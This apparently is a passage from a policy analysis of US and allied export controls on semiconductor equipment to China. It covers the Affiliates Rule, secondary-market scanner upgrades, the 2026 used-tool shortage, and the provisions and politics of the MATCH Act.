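These rules depend on knowing who the buyer is. Until September 2025, the US treated a listed company's subsidiary as legally distinct, so the parent's restrictions did not apply to it, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *White House Issues 1-Year Suspension for BIS 50% Rule Beginning November 10th* (2025). On 29 September 2025 the bureau issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties.

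The shares of different listed owners are counted together. Kharon, a risk-data company, gives the example of two listed companies that own 35% and 15% of a third. Together they own 50%, so the third company counts as restricted, and so does any company in which it holds half the shares.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). Days before that year ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, a listed company's subsidiary is therefore not restricted merely because of who owns it. If the subsidiary acts as a front for its parent, selling to it probably still breaks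 US rules, as Kharon notes, but someone has to discover the arrangement before the rules can be enforced.

The House Select Committee on the CCP investigated how Chinese companies conceal who is buying, and obtained sales data from five toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. The five companies sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in their 2024 financial years, 39% of their combined revenue. Sales to companies that were already on a US restricted list came to $2.98 billion for ASML, $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron and $786 million for the three American firms together. The committee counts companies on any of three lists as restricted, but two of those lists do not limit equipment exports, so these sales were not necessarily illegal or even subject to a licence. The committee alleges no breach of the law.

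The committee's best evidence of substitution comes from Lam's sales. Between 2023 and 2024, sales to already restricted customers fell by about $900 million, while sales to the wider set of companies restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee infers that newer companies had begun buying what the restricted ones could not. It names SwaySure, SiEn and Pengxinxu, which it links to the telecoms company Huawei. The United States did not list these three until December 2024. The inference is plausible, but new fabs would have bought a lot of equipment anyway, and the sales figures do not show whether any machine passed from one company to another.

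The Affiliates Rule might not have helped much here. SwaySure and Pengxinxu share a state-owned parent with Pengxinwei, a chipmaker the United States listed in 2022. The rule extends restrictions from a listed company to its subsidiaries, but not to its owner or sister companies, so if the parent was not listed, its other fabs could still buy equipment.

None of the committee's seven findings concerns used machines. Its data cover sales by five toolmakers, so they exclude dealers' resales and sales by Nikon and Canon. But some of its proposals would affect the used trade. One would stop exporters from selling to anyone except the final user and would require technology that tracks a machine's location, which would make business difficult for dealers that buy for stock. Another would extend country-wide controls to all equipment for 300 mm wafers. Many machines in demand on the Japanese used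 market handle 200 mm wafers, and the proposal would cover those only if officials also judged them to be chokepoints.

### Servicing and second-hand parts

In April 2024 American officials pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing some machines it had already sold in China. Eighteen months later, no ally had matched the American restrictions on tools and services for listed companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. ASML had applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China, and the US had approved none of the applications that the committee saw. The fabs may still have had support, because most of what ASML ships from the Netherlands needs no American approval.

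ASML can carry out basic maintenance on restricted machines but cannot improve them beyond narrow limits. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs, including SMIC's, had found other ways to improve them. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, the fabs bought wafer stages, lenses, sensors and control systems on the secondary market and fitted them to immersion scanners they already owned. Some of the parts came from machines dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, did the work. The summary does not include the number of machines or how much they improved.

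The sale of a better wafer stage matters more for AI chips than the sale of another old stepper. China's AI chips depend on 7 nm-class production, where repeated patterning leaves little room for alignment errors. In a chip whose metal lines repeat every 40 nm, each line is about 20 nm wide. An alignment error of 2.4 nm is 12% of that width, and an error of 1.5 nm is 7.5%. On a power chip with 350 nm features, either error is less than 1%. A better wafer stage can therefore increase the number of working chips per wafer on an advanced line, while an extra i-line stepper only adds capacity for coarse patterns.

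China also has many scanners to improve. In early 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC alone had more than a hundred DUV machines and could reorganise them to process well over 100,000 7 nm wafers a month. It argued that controls on new machines would fail unless governments also stopped the supply of parts and servicing.

Output has stayed far below that potential. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, although one outside analysis put the figure at 800,000. That analysis projected that production would fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if China remained short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. If memory is the bottleneck, better scanners on logic-chip production lines will not add many finished AI chips until China can make or buy more memory.

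US rules already cover some of this activity, including add-ons that raise a restricted scanner's output. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of warning signs also includes a request to service a machine that a third party has altered for more advanced work. But the same wafer stage can be an ordinary replacement in one scanner and an upgrade in another. Tom's Hardware points out that the two are hard to tell apart, especially when the toolmaker isn't doing the work. Restricting ASML's servicing could make upgrades harder to detect, because fabs would have more reason to buy second-hand parts and ASML's engineers would visit less often.

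## Scarce used machines and the fight over the MATCH Act, 2026

By the summer of 2026 Chinese fabs were struggling to buy used machines as well as new ones. Chipmakers around the world were adding capacity for AI data centres, and the wait for new tools had passed a year, according to the South Korean newspaper report *신규도 중고도 없다* ("Neither new nor used", ETNews, 2026). Toolmakers were expanding, but factories and cleanrooms take a long time to build. Toolmakers were also short of chips for their machines, because suppliers were prioritising data centres.

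Buyers faced long waits for new tools, as they had in 2022, when the wait was about 18 months, but now the supply of used tools had shrunk. Samsung and SK hynix, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, were increasingly keeping machines they would once have sold. They reused them for mature chips or for advanced packaging, which combines several chips in one unit. New fabs in India and Vietnam were also competing with Chinese fabs for the machines still for sale. Fewer sellers and more buyers should push prices up, as they did in 2021, though prices for lithography machines may have moved differently.

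SurplusGLOBAL, the Korean dealer, was expanding anyway. It had finished a building of about 43,000 square metres at Yongin, south of Seoul, and planned to open it in September, according to ETNews' *세계 최대 반도체 중고장비·부품 마켓, 용인서 문 연다* (2026). One floor is for displaying and trading parts, and the rest stores used tools. The company had listed about 60,000 parts and wanted to reach 100,000 by the end of the year. In August SurplusGLOBAL (2026) also announced a shop inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat, where customers in China can search for tools and parts and send enquiries.

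SurplusGLOBAL buys and resells machines, and now also lets other companies sell through its online marketplace, SemiMarket, where about 100 had registered. This may make export checks harder, because a dealer that owns its stock classifies each machine and vets each buyer itself, while on a marketplace much of that work presumably falls to the sellers, some of them small.

### Chinese-made machines

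A fab that can't find a foreign machine, new or used, may buy a Chinese one. In 2025, Chinese-made tools accounted for about 23% of Chinese companies' spending on new equipment and 35% of the machines installed in their fabs, up from 25% a year earlier. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) attributes these figures to Jiwei, a Chinese analysis firm.

The second figure is hard to believe if it covers every machine in China's fabs. If the total grew by a fifth during 2025 and nothing was scrapped, about 85% of the additions would have to be Chinese-made for the share to rise from 25% to 35%. The figure more likely counts machines installed during the year. Either way, the gains were mostly in etching, deposition and other equipment that is easier to develop, and the Chinese share of lithography remained low.

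Immersion scanners are especially difficult to build. Chinese toolmakers reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025. Meeting the 2027 target would bring their annual output to about 15% of ASML's 2025 shipments, and these counts don't measure how well the machines align patterns or how many wafers they process per hour. For several years, a Chinese fab that wants more immersion capacity will probably still depend on foreign machines, including used ones.

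### What the MATCH Act would restrict

In April 2026, Republicans and Democrats in both houses of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Its supporters want to stop sales of immersion scanners to China while China still depends on them.

The original House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and its Senate counterpart, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require controls on every immersion DUV machine going to China. The alignment limits in current US rules would no longer matter, so sending the NXT:1980i anywhere in China would again require a licence, which officials would refuse. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt. The bills also cover some etching and deposition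 tools.

A separate part of each bill restricts particular Chinese fabs and toolmakers, whatever machine they want to buy. It covers fabs that make advanced chips, along with all the fabs of SMIC, Huawei, the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, and Hua Hong, a contract chipmaker known mainly for mature chips. None of them could receive any item that the United States can bring under its export rules. That includes a foreign machine with any American content, or with a chip presumably made using American technology. US officials presume this of nearly every chip, so a 25-year-old stepper would almost certainly count.

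The same fabs would lose servicing for machines they already own. The bills define servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, refurbishing, software updates, training and remote advice. So a dealer could break the rules by sending an engineer to get an old machine running, even if the machine had arrived legally.

Allied countries that make controlled equipment would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they did not, the United States would extend its controls to equipment exported from those countries, either directly or by restricting the use of essential components.

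The House text has since become more lenient. For a committee session on 22 April, Michael Baumgartner, the Washington Republican who sponsors the bill, proposed replacing its text with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June he offered a similar version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill.

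| | Senate bill, April | House text for the defence bill, June |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for controlled machines | Officials deny them | Officials normally deny them |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | Officials deny licences | Licence required, normally denied |
| Hua Hong's mature-chip fabs | Restricted | Not automatically restricted |
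| Expiry | None | After five years |

In late November, EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) still gave the deadline as 150 days, which is correct for the Senate bill but not for the June House text. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, allies would have until late May 2027 under the Senate text and late August under the House text, before any extension. All versions of the bill acknowledge that Chinese buyers might stockpile machines during a delay. Dealers saw a similar rush of enquiries in early 2023, before Japan announced what it would control.

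### Used machines, parts and dealers abroad

None of the versions of the MATCH Act distinguishes new machines from used ones. They define equipment by type, performance or existing control entries, and cover re-exports and transfers within China as well as first sales. The House texts of April and June remove one parameter, apparently the alignment limit, from an existing control entry, so they too cover all immersion machines.

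Suppose that Japan has not adopted matching rules and a Japanese dealer wants to sell a used machine to one of the following buyers:

| Machine and Chinese buyer | Senate bill | June House text |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanner, any Chinese-owned fab | Barred | Barred |
| i-line stepper, independent power-chip fab | Probably allowed | Allowed unless officials add it |
| i-line stepper, Hua Hong mature-chip fab | Barred | Allowed unless officials add it |
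| i-line stepper, SMIC mature-chip fab | Barred | Barred |

A broadly worded clause makes it unclear how the Senate bill would treat an independent fab. The clause covers all chipmaking equipment that already needs a licence for "any destination in a country of concern". Those countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea, and even an old stepper needs an American licence to go to North Korea. Read literally, the clause could therefore extend a China-wide ban to old steppers. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and the June House text drops the clause.

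Officials could also add older machines deliberately. The test in the Senate bill is whether China makes enough comparable tools to meet 75% of current demand from the countries of concern. A comparable tool is one that an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be as willing to buy as the market leader's. A dry ArF scanner might well meet the test for control, because few chipmakers outside China would choose a Chinese one over ASML's. The June House text includes a similar test, based on whether China makes comparable equipment in high volume, but does not define what that means.

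All versions of the bill cover components. The April and June House texts direct officials to consider light sources, optics and lasers in particular, so a used lens or laser for an immersion scanner could need a licence even when sold to an unlisted fab. A restricted fab also could not buy ordinary spare parts that fell within the bill's very broad definition of items the United States can control.

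How the MATCH Act would apply to a dealer in a third country is less clear. If an ally refused to cooperate, the Senate bill would extend US controls to equipment exported from that ally. But an immersion scanner that left the Netherlands in 2018 might now be in a country that makes no chipmaking equipment. Its owner would not be exporting it from the Netherlands, so a narrow regulation might miss the sale. The April and June House texts add re-exports from allied countries that have not cooperated. This could cover a Dutch machine in Japan, but not necessarily one in a country outside that group. Officials could write wider rules under their existing powers, and US law already covers some of these sales.

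The Senate text also restricts companies that have joint ventures, research agreements or any "other similar type of arrangement" with the named Chinese firms. A small dealer would struggle to discover such ties.

### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April. An anonymous explainer site, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, gives the vote as 36 to 8. By the summer, neither the House nor the Senate had voted on its version, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*.

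Supporters turned to the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. The House passed its version in July (Office of the Speaker, *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026), and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). American Compass published a letter in which it, Heritage Action and a third conservative group urged House leaders to put stronger chip export controls in the final text.

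Attaching the MATCH Act to the defence bill was still a plan on 25 November, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal 凤凰网 that cited the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes. Negotiators could change the text. In early December the act was not law, and no ally's deadline had started.

### The argument over immersion machines

Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents the bill as a way to keep China from buying equipment it cannot build itself. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that DUV machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them, so cutting off support could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

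A single missing part can stop a machine and cause losses across a production line, according to an ETNews report on the parts shortage at older fabs. Scanners also need regular adjustment to keep their alignment accurate.

But Chinese fabs were already using independent engineers and second-hand parts to upgrade immersion scanners in 2025. A ban would give them more reason to do so, and to copy parts they could not buy. Their repairs may be slower or less accurate than ASML's, in which case output would fall gradually. The machines could therefore become "obsolete within a few years", but this is far from certain, particularly as Chinese fabs can strip some machines to keep others running. The 2026 shortage makes it harder to find machines to strip, because other buyers are taking used scanners that could have supplied parts.

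ASML objects that the bill would speed up China's own toolmaking. The company has an obvious interest in making this argument, since China accounted for roughly 20% of its sales in 2026, according to 凤凰网. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. IO+ describes the bill as barring ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China. This overstates at least the June House text, under which ASML could still sell dry scanners to independent Chinese fabs unless officials added them.

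The growth of Chinese etching and deposition equipment gives ASML's argument some support. 이 links the growth partly to American export controls and partly to the worldwide equipment shortage. But Chinese fabs already have a strong reason to want domestic immersion scanners, since they can't buy EUV machines and can't count on future access to foreign immersion scanners. The bill would guarantee Chinese toolmakers more customers, but they lack more than customers, and the bill could also slow them down by restricting their access to parts and technology. ASML is probably right that a ban would increase Chinese investment in lithography, but it is very uncertain how much sooner that would produce a competitive machine.

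Supporters can answer that China will try to replace ASML anyway, so a ban is most effective while few replacements exist. That argument is strong for the next few years, since about five Chinese immersion machines are planned for 2026, but it will weaken as Chinese toolmakers deliver more good machines.

The Dutch government's main objection to the bill is that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions, as Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said on a visit to Beijing on 25 November. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and "extra-jurisdictional". Dutch members of parliament backed the government, and some called for European measures to protect companies such as ASML. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said on 30 November that controls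 between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that many people in Washington think allies have moved too slowly. That complaint has some basis on servicing, since no ally had matched the American restrictions on listed companies by October 2025. But the Dutch rule on the NXT:1980i has been wider than the American one since December 2024. Dutch officials can still approve sales under that rule, and the bill would make them refuse nearly all.

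The bill's drafters seem aware that forcing allies has drawbacks. In the Senate text, they call a negotiated agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and ask officials to look for positive incentives. A threat may help to get such an agreement, but it may also make it harder for a Dutch government to accept one without appearing to give in.

China could retaliate against companies that comply with the MATCH Act. In April 2026, its State Council issued rules that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial and harmful to Chinese interests, according to People's Daily Online, a state outlet that opposes the bill. American law could then forbid a dealer with offices in both South Korea and China from making a sale, and Chinese authorities could punish the dealer for refusing. People's Daily Online reports no such penalty over the MATCH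 Act, which had not yet become law.

### Whether to control older machines

The case for controlling i-line and KrF machines is less about AI chips than about dependence on China for mature chips. China subsidises its chip industry heavily, and its fabs could produce more mature chips than the market can absorb. Low prices might then drive companies elsewhere out of business, leaving carmakers or weapons manufacturers dependent on Chinese suppliers. Cutting off used machines would slow the expansion of Chinese fabs, especially those that can't wait a year for new machines. It might also help the Japanese fabs that Chinese buyers have been outbidding.

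The MATCH Act would only partly restrict China's access to equipment for mature chips. The Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* says the immersion ban covers tools for both advanced and "legacy" (mature) chips. SMIC could not buy an old stepper even for its mature-chip fab in Tianjin, but an independent fab making similar chips probably could. Some production might move to independent fabs, which would limit the effect on the total supply of mature chips.

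Under a wider ban, dealers and leasing companies would lose their Chinese customers, and chipmakers outside China would get less for surplus machines. Nikon and Canon would lose some sales of new i-line steppers if the ban covered those. The losses would be smaller in 2026 than in a weak market, because buyers in India and Vietnam also want used machines. Their demand reduces the number of machines that reach China, with or without a ban.

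Enforcement is a bigger problem. Old steppers are cheap and have often changed hands several times. They are hard to track through customs data, and hard to track by any means once they are in China. Officials checking thousands of old machines would also have less time for immersion scanners, which are fewer, more valuable and much more useful for making AI chips.

A government worried about cheap chips can put a tariff on them instead of banning exports of used machines. Tariffs are hard to apply because most chips enter a country inside finished products, and customs officers would need to know which chips each product contains. But tariffs cover chips made on Chinese-built machines and on machines China already owns, which an export ban on used steppers would not affect. The argument for a ban is therefore strongest where China cannot easily make the machine itself. In lithography, that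 probably means dry ArF and the better KrF scanners, rather than the i-line steppers that dealers in Japan have been selling for years.
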